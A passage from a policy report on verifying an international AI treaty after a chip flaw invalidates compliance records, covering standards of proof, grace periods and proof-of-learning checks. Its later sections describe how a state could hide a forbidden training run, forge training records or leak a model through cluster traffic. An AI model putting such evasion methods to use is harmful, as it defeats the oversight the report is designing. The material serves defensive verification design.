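Iran's foreign ministry replied that the so-called non-compliance resulted from the US and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks reasonably explain why inspectors have been unable to check the uranium since June 2025, at least for the weeks when they had to leave for their own safety. They do not explain the non-compliance finding, which the Board adopted the day before the first attack. Because the two findings were not kept separate, each side could respond to the one that suited it.

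Iran had made the opposite mistake in its reply to the IAEA's May 2025 report. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion reaffirmed that the programme was peaceful. An absence of evidence supports that conclusion if inspectors had a good chance of finding a diversion, but much less if they could not look. State A would make the same mistake if it described an unverified period as three years of compliance.

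An AI agreement could make unverified status less accusatory by applying it without a vote on any particular state. If the technical body confirms the flaw, the status would apply automatically to every party that used the affected chips. State B would then become unverified on the same day and for the same reason as State A, and would have to open its own records before complaining about State A's. Any allegation that State A knew of the flaw or destroyed records would require a separate finding, with its own evidence and consequences.

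## Setting the standard of proof

In the invented case, the chance that State A broke the training limit was 4.5% after a surviving layer gave a clean result, or 15% if State A probably knew of the flaw. The standard of proof determines what State B may do at either probability.

### The levels in use

Courts define most standards in words and rarely attach a percentage, so the figures in this table are only a rough guide.

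| Standard | What it roughly requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that make a breach a real possibility, even if it is well below 50% | Police stops in many countries |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a sensible person to think the breach happened | UN fact-finding missions |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not, so just over 50% | Most civil cases and much international fact-finding |
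| Clear and convincing evidence | Well over 50%, perhaps 75% | Some disputes over the use of force |
| Fully conclusive evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative, perhaps 95% | Genocide claims between states, and criminal convictions |

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. Bills (2025) found in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* that the court's practice is inconsistent and that it rarely explains its choice. In boundary disputes, it tends to pick the claim that the evidence makes most plausible. When one state accuses another of using force illegally, the court has asked for "clear and convincing", "convincing" or "conclusive" evidence in different cases.

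The wording of the standard can decide the outcome. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States argued that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled against the United States on this point, though the United States might well have won on the balance of probabilities.

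The International Court of Justice is strictest about genocide. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide case, Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because the case concerned a state's responsibility, not a criminal conviction. Serbia argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges chose a standard much closer to Serbia's, holding that charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence, both that genocide took place and that the accused state was responsible for it.

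Bosnia also claimed that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish it. For these claims the court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that the killing of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. Serbia had not committed the genocide, the court found, but had breached its duty to prevent it.

Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its top defence council, and Bosnia asked the court to obtain the full text. The court declined, and its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented partly for that reason. A very high standard of proof is hard to defend when the accused state holds the best evidence and can withhold it.

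In a separate opinion in a later case between Croatia and Serbia (International Court of Justice, 2015), Judge Giorgio Gaja objected that the court was treating states too much like individual criminal defendants. The court has kept the standard anyway. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (International Court of Justice, 2026), decided on 19 November, it for the first time held a state directly responsible for committing genocide, as Becker and Trapp note in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026). The judges split 9 to 6 over the proof of intent, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). In the second part of that commentary, Marko Milanovic adds that "fully conclusive" is in practice the same as beyond reasonable doubt.

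UN investigators had examined the same events using the lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". The court found their methods rigorous but still treated their findings with some caution. An AI treaty's technical body could have the same difficulty if it uses a low standard of proof and a council later relies on its report to impose sanctions.

The court also restricts what it will infer from circumstantial evidence. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, separates this rule from the standard of proof. Without proof of a general plan, the court infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, writes that the judges in the Myanmar case agreed on this test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

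If State B found unexplained chip-hours, State A could keep this test from being met by offering any reasonable lawful explanation, such as secret military work that the agreement permits. Klamberg wants courts to check whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation, which would at least require State A to give evidence for its account.

### Carlson's case for a lower standard

Carlson favours judging nuclear compliance on the balance of probabilities rather than waiting for conclusive proof. Carlson argues that inspectors are unlikely to catch a state in the act, because a state facing exposure would refuse them entry and then dispute whether the refusal broke the rules. If the IAEA needed certainty, it might not warn anyone until the state already had a weapon.

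The model safeguards agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that this phrase means the IAEA doesn't have to prove what the missing material was for. But an unknown purpose is not enough for the Board to find diversion. The Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. If it can't reach that conclusion, it can still make the separate "not able to verify" finding.

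Only part of this reasoning applies to State A's past conduct. Carlson's main concern is timely warning, and a warning about a training run that ended two years ago is already late. The forbidden model may still exist and someone may still use it, but that is mainly a reason to look for it. At a 15% probability of breach, the balance of probabilities rules out a finding of breach but doesn't settle whether State B may send more inspectors.

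### Weighing the two mistakes

State B can get a more useful standard by comparing the harm from two possible errors. It could act against a state that complied (a false accusation) or leave alone a state that cheated (a missed breach). Let p be the probability of a breach, F the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from a missed breach.

1. If State B acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
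2. If State B does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.
3. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: act when p is greater than F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

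O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) sets out a more general version that puts a value on each of four outcomes: accusing or not accusing a state that did or did not cheat. M is then the difference in value between accusing a cheating state and not accusing it, so it measures only the harm that State B would prevent by acting. That may be much less than the harm the breach does.

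Suppose State B is considering trade sanctions. Wrongful sanctions might destroy the agreement, so F is 7. Justified sanctions would deter others but could not undo a finished training run, so M is 3. The threshold is 7/(7 + 3), or 70%.

Adding monitoring by mistake does much less harm. An unnecessary inspection wastes time and annoys State A, so F is 1. Failing to inspect a state that cheated could leave a forbidden model hidden and let the cheating continue, so M is 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

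These costs are invented, but they allow a comparison:

| Chance of a breach | Expected cost of sanctions | Expected cost of no sanctions | Expected cost of extra monitoring | Expected cost of no extra monitoring | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 6.69 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.41 | Neither |
| 10% | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No sanctions; monitoring breaks even |
| 15% | 5.95 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Extra monitoring only |

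The 10% row applies if State B has no surviving layer and no sign that State A knew of the flaw. Any further ground for suspicion would then justify monitoring, but sanctions would require much stronger evidence.

### Why one agreement needs several standards

If the agreement required a 70% probability of violation for every response, State B could not inspect more closely at 15%, even though inspecting would be the less harmful choice. If it required only 10%, State B could impose sanctions at 15%, and about 85 of every 100 such sanctions would hit states that had complied. A 50% threshold would still be too high for monitoring and too low for sanctions.

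The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, raises its standard of proof as the consequences grow. Judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime before issuing an arrest warrant, substantial grounds before sending the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before convicting.

An AI agreement could have intermediate steps too. If wrongly pausing approvals for larger training runs did 1 unit of harm and wrongly failing to pause them did 3, a pause would require a 25% probability of a violation. The probability for State A would be too low at 15%, but high enough at 27%, the earlier estimate for a state that failed to produce records the treaty required.

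A threshold of this kind has a weakness, because p depends on what State B believed before it saw any evidence. O'Neill points out that two governments can read the same evidence differently without either being irrational, since one may have distrusted the other state from the start. This table gives the strength of evidence that State B would need to reach 70%:

| State B's starting estimate of a breach | How many times likelier the evidence must be if State A cheated than if it complied |
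|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 30% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 1, so State B needs no evidence at all |

A hostile government could meet the standard through distrust alone if it can choose its own starting estimate of how likely it is that the accused state violated the agreement. For sanctions, the agreement should fix that estimate in advance or require strong evidence specific to the accused state. This matters less for monitoring, where a mistake does little harm.

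### Why better verification can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. O'Neill used game theory to show that a better verification system can sometimes leave the inspecting government less sure what happened.

In the model, one state decides whether to cheat. The other gets a "guilty" or "innocent" reading from a test and decides whether to accuse. The inspected state knows how much it would gain by cheating, while the inspector knows only the range of possible gains. Each side chooses its best strategy, given what it expects the other to do. O'Neill calculates the results for two tests:

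| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty reading if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Guilty reading if the state complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a breach after a guilty reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a breach after an innocent reading | 50% | 3% |

In 1,000 cases with the original test, about 533 states cheat. The test gives a guilty reading for 160 of them and for 93 states that complied. With the better test, only about 116 states cheat. It gives a guilty reading for 88 of them, but also for 88 of the 884 that complied. The inspector is much better off with the better test, but a guilty reading is now right only half the time because so few states cheat.

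A better test can increase cheating. In O'Neill's second example, cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% because the new test suits an inspector who accuses more cautiously. But the inspector accuses 10% of compliant states, down from about 24%, and both sides prefer the new test.

Both results matter for thresholds that the parties fix in advance. In the first example the two mistakes are equally bad for the inspector, so the cost rule sets the standard at 50%, which is also the probability of guilt after a guilty reading from the better test. The inspector accuses after about 62% of guilty readings, which is enough to deter most cheating. If the standard were 70%, O'Neill's equations would put cheating at about 23%. At 95% it would be about 71%, because states tempted to cheat would know that a guilty reading seldom led to an accusation.

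A very high standard of proof protects honest states but weakens deterrence somewhat. A standard can deter cheating only if states know about it when they decide whether to cheat, so lowering it after the flaw in the evidence becomes public cannot deter a training run from two years earlier.

The model assumes that both sides know how good the test is. That assumption fails for the affected period if State A knew of the flaw, because State A then knew the test was unlikely to catch a violation, while State B believed it was a good test. State B therefore could not assume that the risk of being caught had deterred State A from cheating.

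O'Neill also discusses earlier models in which the inspector commits to a threshold before seeing the evidence. The inspector gains if others believe the commitment, but keeping it sometimes means accusing a state it thinks is innocent and putting the treaty at risk. Governments will doubt that the inspector would do this unless something forces it to. The treaty can do that for minor consequences, by making extra monitoring start automatically. Automatic sanctions are much less credible, and imposing them by mistake would do more damage.

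### Acting on ambiguous findings about AI

Baker and colleagues expect conclusions about AI compliance to be probabilistic too, such as a 90% chance that a state complied. Their five responses to an ambiguous finding, described earlier, range from requesting clarification to imposing a partial penalty. They don't set a standard of proof for any of them, but the cost rule suggests a way to do so.

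Requesting clarification has almost no downside, so any specific doubt should be enough to justify it. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle such requests.

A focused investigation costs more. Inspectors might check a larger random sample of chips or question more staff at the site in doubt. Whether or not they found clearer evidence, the doubt would shrink. The expense also gives the inspected state a reason to avoid ambiguous results. After an investigation, State B would have a better estimate before it had to decide about sanctions.

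More intrusive checks put secrets at risk. A compliance test would normally reveal only a yes or a no. Inspectors could ask for more, but Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm. As a last resort, inspectors might read the state's code directly, which would end confidentiality altogether. Each step makes a false accusation more harmful, so each needs a higher standard of proof than the one before.

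Shutting down a state's computing clusters is expensive and does little about a past breach, so it should require a very high standard of proof unless State B has evidence that the breach is continuing.

Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to stop a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a significant one. O'Neill's inspector similarly makes an accusation after only some of the readings that indicate guilt. But a government would struggle to explain why it had decided at random whether to impose sanctions, so a partial penalty seems more practical.

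A smaller penalty does not automatically justify a lower standard, though. If halving the sanctions halves both the harm of punishing a compliant party and the benefit of punishing a violator, from 7 and 3 to 3.5 and 1.5, the threshold is still 70%. It falls only if the smaller penalty reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit.

### Who sets the costs

State A would suffer most from a false accusation and State B from a missed breach, so each will exaggerate the harm of the error it fears more. Once the flaw is public, both will also know roughly how strong the evidence is, and each can choose a standard of proof that gives the result it wants.

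State A would probably cite the genocide cases and demand fully conclusive evidence, even to justify an inspection. State B might reply that a forbidden model could cause a catastrophe. If State B raised the harm assigned to a missed breach from 3 to 693, the threshold for sanctions would fall to 1%, and State A could be punished on a 4.5% probability of a breach.

State B's argument fails unless sanctions would prevent the catastrophe, because M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. A 1% threshold would also let State A impose sanctions on State B, which lost the same records. A simple way to check any proposed standard is to ask whether its supporters would accept it if they were the accused.

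This kind of bargaining has precedents. O'Neill observes that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile agreements by demanding unambiguous verification, and that some made accusations in the hope of weakening existing ones. In the IAEA, the pressure has sometimes been against finding a violation. According to Carlson, Iran's non-compliance was clear in 2003, but the Board took three years to say so. Members worried that Iran might stop cooperating or leave the treaty, and that the Security Council might not agree on a response. Governments have a reason to avoid a finding if it leads to a single heavy consequence that they fear.

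Rules are also difficult to write while a case is being decided. Australia suggested guidelines on non-compliance in 2004, while the IAEA Board was considering undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt. The Board found those breaches serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. In 2022, Carlson was still calling for an accepted definition of non-compliance.

When the parties sign the agreement, neither state can be sure whether it will later be the accuser or the accused. If they set the standards of proof then, both have a reason to weigh the risk of wrongly finding a violation fairly against the risk of missing a real one. A state with much better intelligence agencies can expect to do more of the accusing, and a state that already plans to cheat will want high standards. But the parties still have a better chance of agreeing at signing than after a flaw in the evidence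 appears.

Fixed standards have drawbacks. Carlson warns against a rigid approach because the facts of each case are complex, but also wants decisions to be consistent and predictable. A cheating state may learn from a published threshold how much suspicion it can safely attract. The consequences of a wrong judgment may also change, for instance if more capable models make a missed breach more dangerous.

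The agreement could therefore set the list of consequences, the standard of proof for each and the starting estimate, and leave the technical body to judge the evidence. The parties could review the standards every few years as AI changes. A new standard should apply only to months after it is adopted, so that nobody can change the rules for a period already in dispute.

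## Setting the grace period

An unverified status can last for years if nobody has to produce anything by a set date, as the IAEA has found with Iran. The usual remedy is a grace period, the time a party has to rebuild its evidence before a consequence follows. Drafters have to decide when the period starts, how long it lasts, what justifies an extension, what each state must file during it and what happens when it ends.

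Medicines and securities regulators have had to make these choices after learning that they couldn't trust a contractor's tests or audits.

### Medicines tested at GVK and Synapse

GVK Biosciences, a research company in Hyderabad, India, ran studies for makers of generic medicines. French inspectors found that its staff had manipulated heart traces in some studies over at least five years. Because so many staff were involved for so long, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) doubted all the data from the site. It reviewed over 1,000 products, counting each form and strength of a medicine separately (EMA, *GVK Biosciences*, 2015).

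EMA sorted the products by whether data from other sources supported them. About 300 had enough supporting data and stayed on the market. The agency recommended suspending about 700 others, although it had no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective. National authorities could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no adequate alternative, in which case its maker had 12 months to submit new data.

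Something similar happened after Spanish inspectors found irregular data at Synapse Labs in Pune. Of over 400 medicines tested there, only about 35 had enough other data, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023). This time, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), national authorities could postpone suspending a critical medicine for up to two years, but the company had to submit its data within one year. That leaves up to a year to assess the data. The European Commission (2024) said the transition balanced the need for the data against the need for continuous supply.

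The agency gave extra time to the medicines that patients could least do without, which were not necessarily the ones with the best evidence. Other medicines without supporting data got no grace period after the decision, presumably because patients could switch to an equivalent. Products with independent data didn't need one. Likewise, State A wouldn't need a grace period for any month that an unaffected verification layer covered well.

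### The BF Borgers audits

On 3 May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred the accounting firm BF Borgers for deliberately and systematically failing to carry out proper audits. The order covered 369 clients, and at least 75% of the filings in question relied on deficient work, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*.

Under the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), a new annual report needed a fresh audit of every year it presented, including years BF Borgers had already audited. Companies did not automatically have to amend reports they had already filed, but they had to consider whether those reports needed correcting.

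An AI agreement could make the same distinction. State B would not reopen every approval it had granted based on the old attestations, but State A could not cite those attestations in a new application.

The quarterly reports were more urgent, because many were due by mid-May. A company that files a notice of lateness normally gets five extra days. The SEC (2024) extended this to 30 days, but only for companies that had filed the notice on time. It explained that a significant number of companies needed new accountants, the supply of qualified ones was "finite", and the new accountants needed time to do the reviews. The order came on 20 May, which was the last day of the normal five-day extension for a company whose report was due on 15 May.

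Thirty days was still too short for some of BF Borgers' clients. The firm lost 149 clients that quarter, and 47 other firms took on at least one of them, but many were still looking for an auditor at the end of September (Keohane, *Auditor changes roundup*, 2024). Its biggest client, Trump Media, had found a new auditor within days, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024). When checkers are scarce, a uniform deadline favours whoever reaches them first.

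### What determined each length

| Case | Time allowed | Work to redo | Harm from delay | Supply of checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVK, critical medicines | 12 months to file data | New data on the medicine | Patients keep taking a medicine with doubtful test data | Not a stated reason |
| Synapse, critical medicines | 12 months to file data, up to 24 before suspension | New data showing equivalence to the original medicine | The same | Not a stated reason |
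| BF Borgers, quarterly reports | 30 days instead of 5 | A review of one quarter, and perhaps of an earlier one for comparison | Investors wait for reviewed accounts | A stated reason for the extension |

In the medicine cases, the regulators also had to consider that a sudden suspension could leave patients without treatment. Closing State A's data centres while it rebuilt its records would do comparable harm.

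The drug companies could test the same medicine again, but State A cannot rerun its seventh month, so extra time helps only if records of that month still exist somewhere. If State A can show that they don't, the technical body should immediately mark the month as permanently unverified instead of waiting a year.

### How long State A needs

State A's own chips can't produce the new evidence, because they have the flaw. The checks would need trusted clusters, which are groups of chips that both sides can physically secure. Baker and colleagues include building these clusters in their list of remaining tasks.

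A rough calculation shows why the size of those clusters matters. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes new tests of a declared training run that cost about 1.3% of the original training, not counting any part of the run that the verifier repeats in full. If all of State A's work had been training and the technical body tested all of it, the tests would take:

1. 1.3% of 36 months, or about 14 days on the whole fleet of 100,000 chips;
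2. about 3.9 years on 1,000 trusted chips of the same speed;
3. about a year on 4,000.

The technical body could save time by testing only a sample of jobs. But State B lost its records on the same day and needs the same clusters and specialists, so the two states should get equal shares of whatever is available. The treaty could also require the parties to build the clusters before anything goes wrong.

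### What State A could do in the meantime

State A's chips can perform about 10^26 operations in a month, which is about enough for one forbidden run, so State A could complete about twelve during a one-year grace period. The flaw affects present monitoring as well as past records, so State A could do a new run while it was still explaining its activity in the earlier months.

A secret run would be easier to hide if State A could spread it over more time:

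| Time until trusted monitoring resumes | Share of State A's chips needed to finish a new forbidden run |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 96% |
| 90 days | 32% |
| 180 days | 16% |
| 365 days | 8% |

The parties can set a deadline by dividing 29 days, the time the whole fleet would need, by the smallest share of chips whose diversion the surviving checks would notice. If power meters and inspectors would notice the diversion of 20% of the chips, monitoring has to resume within about 145 days. If they would miss any diversion smaller than 40%, it has to resume within about 72 days. A run that State A had started before the discovery would need less time, so the actual deadline should be shorter.

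Finke uses similar reasoning to choose how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). Finke imagines an outside state that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such build so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. In the invented case the chips are already installed, so the same reasoning gives about one month.

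New monitoring is therefore urgent, but accounting for past compliance can take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a lawful run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations could now match a model that State A trained at the limit two years ago. Catching that old breach quickly matters less than it once did, unless State A has used the model to build something better. A year without monitoring matters more, because by the end of it a run a third of the size could reach the same capability.

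### Starting the clock

In one earlier case, EMA's *Conditions for lifting the suspension of the Marketing Authorisations* gave the company a year from the European Commission's binding decision. That decision comes long after the first warning. The GVK review opened in September 2014 and the binding decision came in July 2015, and the Synapse review also took about ten months. Companies could use that time, and some had already submitted new studies to the French regulator by the summer of 2024, according to ANSM's *Synapse Labs : la Commission européenne impose la suspension des autorisations* (2024).

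An AI agreement can't spend ten months confirming a flaw if State A could do a forbidden run in one month. The duty to stop deleting records should begin when someone reports the flaw to the technical body, because a false alarm would only use some storage. The other deadlines should run from the day the technical body confirms the flaw, or from 14 days after the report if it hasn't decided by then. Without that limit, a state could delay these deadlines by disputing the technical details.

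### A staged timetable

A single deadline at the end of the year would let State A file nothing for 11 months. These stages would suit the invented case:

| Deadline | What each state files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours after someone reports the flaw | Confirmation that it has stopped deleting records | Nobody can recover deleted records later |
| Day 5 after the flaw is confirmed | A list of affected chips and sites | Each state should already have this |
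| Day 30 | An inventory of surviving records, with a commitment for each archive | A state has little time to invent records |
| Day 60 | Evidence that replacement monitoring works | A new forbidden run would need about half the chips |
| Day 180 | Records for the largest sites and jobs | These could most easily have hidden a forbidden run |
| Day 365 | All remaining records | The tests would take about a year on 4,000 trusted chips |
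| Month 18 | Nothing; the technical body publishes its finding | Assessment takes time too |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the two shortest deadlines. A state must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model, allows ten days for clarification. They shortened the period because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may prove too long.

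The commitment at day 30 is a short cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change to an archive. It stops State A from using the rest of the year to improve a false story, but it doesn't prove that the archive is genuine, since State A could have forged it earlier. Iraq also had 30 days for its declaration in 2002, but it had to give a complete account, while this inventory would only list what exists.

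France's nuclear regulator, ASN, set staged deadlines for reviewing the records of Creusot Forge, a plant that made reactor parts. ASN had asked the plant's owner, Areva NP, to review its manufacturing quality, and this revealed irregularities in some of the manufacturing files. According to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), the power company EDF had to review each reactor's files at least two months before that reactor restarted after refuelling, and finish the whole review by the end of 2018. ASN would not authorise a restart until it had analysed the results, which gave EDF a financial reason to hurry because a closed reactor earns nothing.

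EDF delivered the reviews, and ASN found no part that needed repair or immediate replacement. But ASN kept one reactor closed for nearly 20 months because of a suspect part. The manufacturer took about a year to file its evidence, and ASN then took eight months to clear the part. A timetable that covers only the accused party's work misses such delays.

An AI agreement could add the French condition to the fixed dates. To get approval for a large training run at a particular data centre, State A would have to file that site's old records two months beforehand. State A would then rebuild the records for its most important sites first, without State B having to press for them.

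### Extensions

Some delays are outside State A's control. The trusted clusters may be fully booked, the technical body may be late with a decision, or a fire or an attack may make a site inaccessible. A state that started late or hired too few people should not get more time for that reason. Secrecy should not be grounds for more time either, provided that the treaty lets a neutral body examine sensitive files.

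The SEC's condition is worth copying. State A would have to ask for an extension before the deadline, explain the delay and file whatever it had finished. The technical body would then extend the deadline only for the affected site, and by no more than the time lost to the delay. A shortage of trusted clusters would extend the deadline for both states, because otherwise the state that booked them first would benefit.

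Some deadlines should not be extendable. State A can stop deleting records without a specialist's help, and extra time for the inventory would give it more time to fabricate one. The deadline for new monitoring is harder to set, because a state may fail to install the equipment in time despite an honest effort. The treaty could give the state more time if it limits large training runs while checks are pending.

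### When time runs out

How much State B can infer from a missed deadline depends partly on how long the deadline was. An earlier example assumed that 90% of compliant states and 20% of violators could produce the records that the treaty required. Suppose those figures apply to a 12-month deadline. With three months, many honest states would fail. With 24 months, a few more would succeed, but violators would have longer to make convincing forgeries. These percentages are invented too, and the starting chance of a breach is again 4.5%:

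| Deadline | Compliant states that produce records | Violators that produce records | Chance of a breach if a state produces nothing | Chance of a breach if it produces records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 90% | 20% | 27% | 1.0% |
| 24 months | 92% | 35% | 28% | 1.8% |

A very short deadline makes silence nearly worthless as evidence. Extending the deadline from 12 months to 24 makes silence hardly more suspicious and makes the records less convincing. With these figures, a year is about right, though better protection against forgery would make a longer period safer.

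When the grace period expires, there should be a consequence, but not an automatic finding of breach. When the medicines regulators suspended a product, it lost its authorisation until its maker supplied the missing data, but the suspension did not imply that the product was harmful. State A could similarly lose the right to start its largest training runs until it filed the records for the sites concerned.

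That consequence should end when State A files good evidence, even if late. Otherwise State A would have no reason to keep looking after the deadline. If the technical body agrees that the evidence no longer exists, State A should be able to regain its rights by accepting closer monitoring. Without that option, an honest state could lose its rights forever.

### Leniency for early disclosure

During the grace period, a state that broke the rule has to choose between confessing and hoping nobody finds out. Without leniency, it has almost no reason to confess.

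Suppose the penalty for a proven breach is 10, and State A has a secret model worth 3 to it, which it must give up if it confesses or is exposed. If confessing brings the full penalty, State A loses 13 for certain by confessing, but staying silent loses it 13 only if someone exposes the breach. Now suppose the treaty cuts the penalty for a confessed breach to 4. State A then loses 7 by confessing, so it does better to confess if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 7/13, or about 54%.

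Leniency won't persuade State A to confess if it feels safe from discovery. Whistleblower protection makes it feel less safe. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans retaliation against people who report violations, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting, and offers them and their families asylum. State A would know that an engineer who worked on a forbidden run could leave with the evidence at any point in the grace period.

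The main argument against leniency is that a state could count on it when deciding whether to cheat. If State A expected an 80% chance of exposure after the flaw became public, it would lose 10.4 on average by staying silent. The option to confess lowers that loss to 7, so the treaty deters cheating less. The discount for confessing must be small enough that a state that cheats and confesses still ends up worse off than one that complied, even after counting what it gained from using the model.

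In return, State B would learn about a dangerous model that it might never have found, and could insist that it be destroyed or safeguarded. State B would learn less about states that stay silent. If a third of the violators confessed, the chance that a silent state broke the rule would fall only from 4.5% to about 3%.

On balance, a limited discount seems worthwhile, under these conditions:

- State A hands over the model and its logs, and lets verifiers question the staff who did the work.
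- The discount covers only what State A discloses, so it can't confess to a small run to hide a larger one.
- The discount is largest before the day-30 inventory, shrinks after that and ends at expiry.
- State A gets no discount for a breach that the technical body already has evidence of.

State A and State B should be able to confess on the same terms. Competition authorities often reserve full immunity for the first member of a cartel to confess, since each member can expose the others. That rule would make little sense here, because State A probably has no evidence of what State B did.

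The discount could cover sanctions and the surrender of chips, both of which Scher and colleagues list among possible responses to a violation. It should not cover extra monitoring, which State B would need even more after a confession. State B would also have to promise not to leave the agreement merely because State A had confessed. Few governments would find that promise easy to keep if the disclosed model were far ahead of their own, and State A would have to consider that before confessing.

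## Rebuilding the record from stored training data

If State A kept the files from its old training runs, inspectors can repeat small parts of a run and see whether they get the same result. For a run that ended two years ago, this is about the most direct evidence State A could offer. But it works only if State A gave fingerprints of those files to someone outside the flawed system while the run was under way.

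### How inspectors check an old run

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. At each of many thousands of steps, the computer processes a batch of data, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors, and applies the changes. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. To resume exactly from a checkpoint, they usually also need the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the software uses to set the size of each change.

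A check would go roughly like this:

1. During the run, State A computes fingerprints of each checkpoint, of the training data in the order the model sees it, and of the code and settings. It lodges these fingerprints as commitments and keeps the files.
2. After the invalidation, State A loads the files onto a trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside world.
3. The cluster recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the commitments. If State A has changed even one number in a file, they won't match.
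4. Inspectors choose segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. Inspectors confirm that the segments join up, so that each begins with the checkpoint that ended the one before and the last ends with the finished model.

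If everything matches, the inspectors can work out how many operations the run took and whether it stayed under the limit.

Most of this procedure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which adapted proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. Their verifier re-ran a few segments of training and accepted the record if the resulting parameters were close enough to the saved ones. Later papers showed that a forger could construct false records that passed this check.

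Shavit pointed out that forged training records are harder to guard against under a treaty than in an ownership dispute. The forger in an ownership dispute has the finished model but never saw the training. A state hiding a forbidden run has the true record to work from, and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run. Shavit left a provably secure method to future work.

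### Commitments must not depend on the flawed chips

A commitment also dates a file, but the date is only as reliable as the system that recorded it. In one version of Shavit's design, the chips would store fingerprints of the parameters in their own memory at random times. That would fail in the invented case, because anyone who can forge a chip's attestations might also be able to backdate a new fingerprint to month 7. Commitments that only the flawed component recorded are therefore not evidence of what happened in the affected period.

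The simplest independent channel is the other party's archive. If State A sent its commitments to State B every day, State B can look up what it received in month 7. If a flawed chip signed them, the signatures are worthless, but State B can still date the commitments from its own records. A second copy with the technical body would stop either state from disputing what arrived. A typical fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so several thousand would fit in an email.

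Network taps could do the same job without relying on State A to send anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes fingerprints of all the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic and must produce any part the verifier later asks for.

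The design has no processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each side can see what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. This should make a hidden flaw in one processor easier to catch, and such a flaw would not let State A rewrite fingerprints that State B already holds.

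The device misses most of a training run because it records only what enters and leaves the building, which is mostly text going to and from customers, while training happens almost entirely inside. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps for the internal links separately. They estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second by hiding data in the model's answers. That would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

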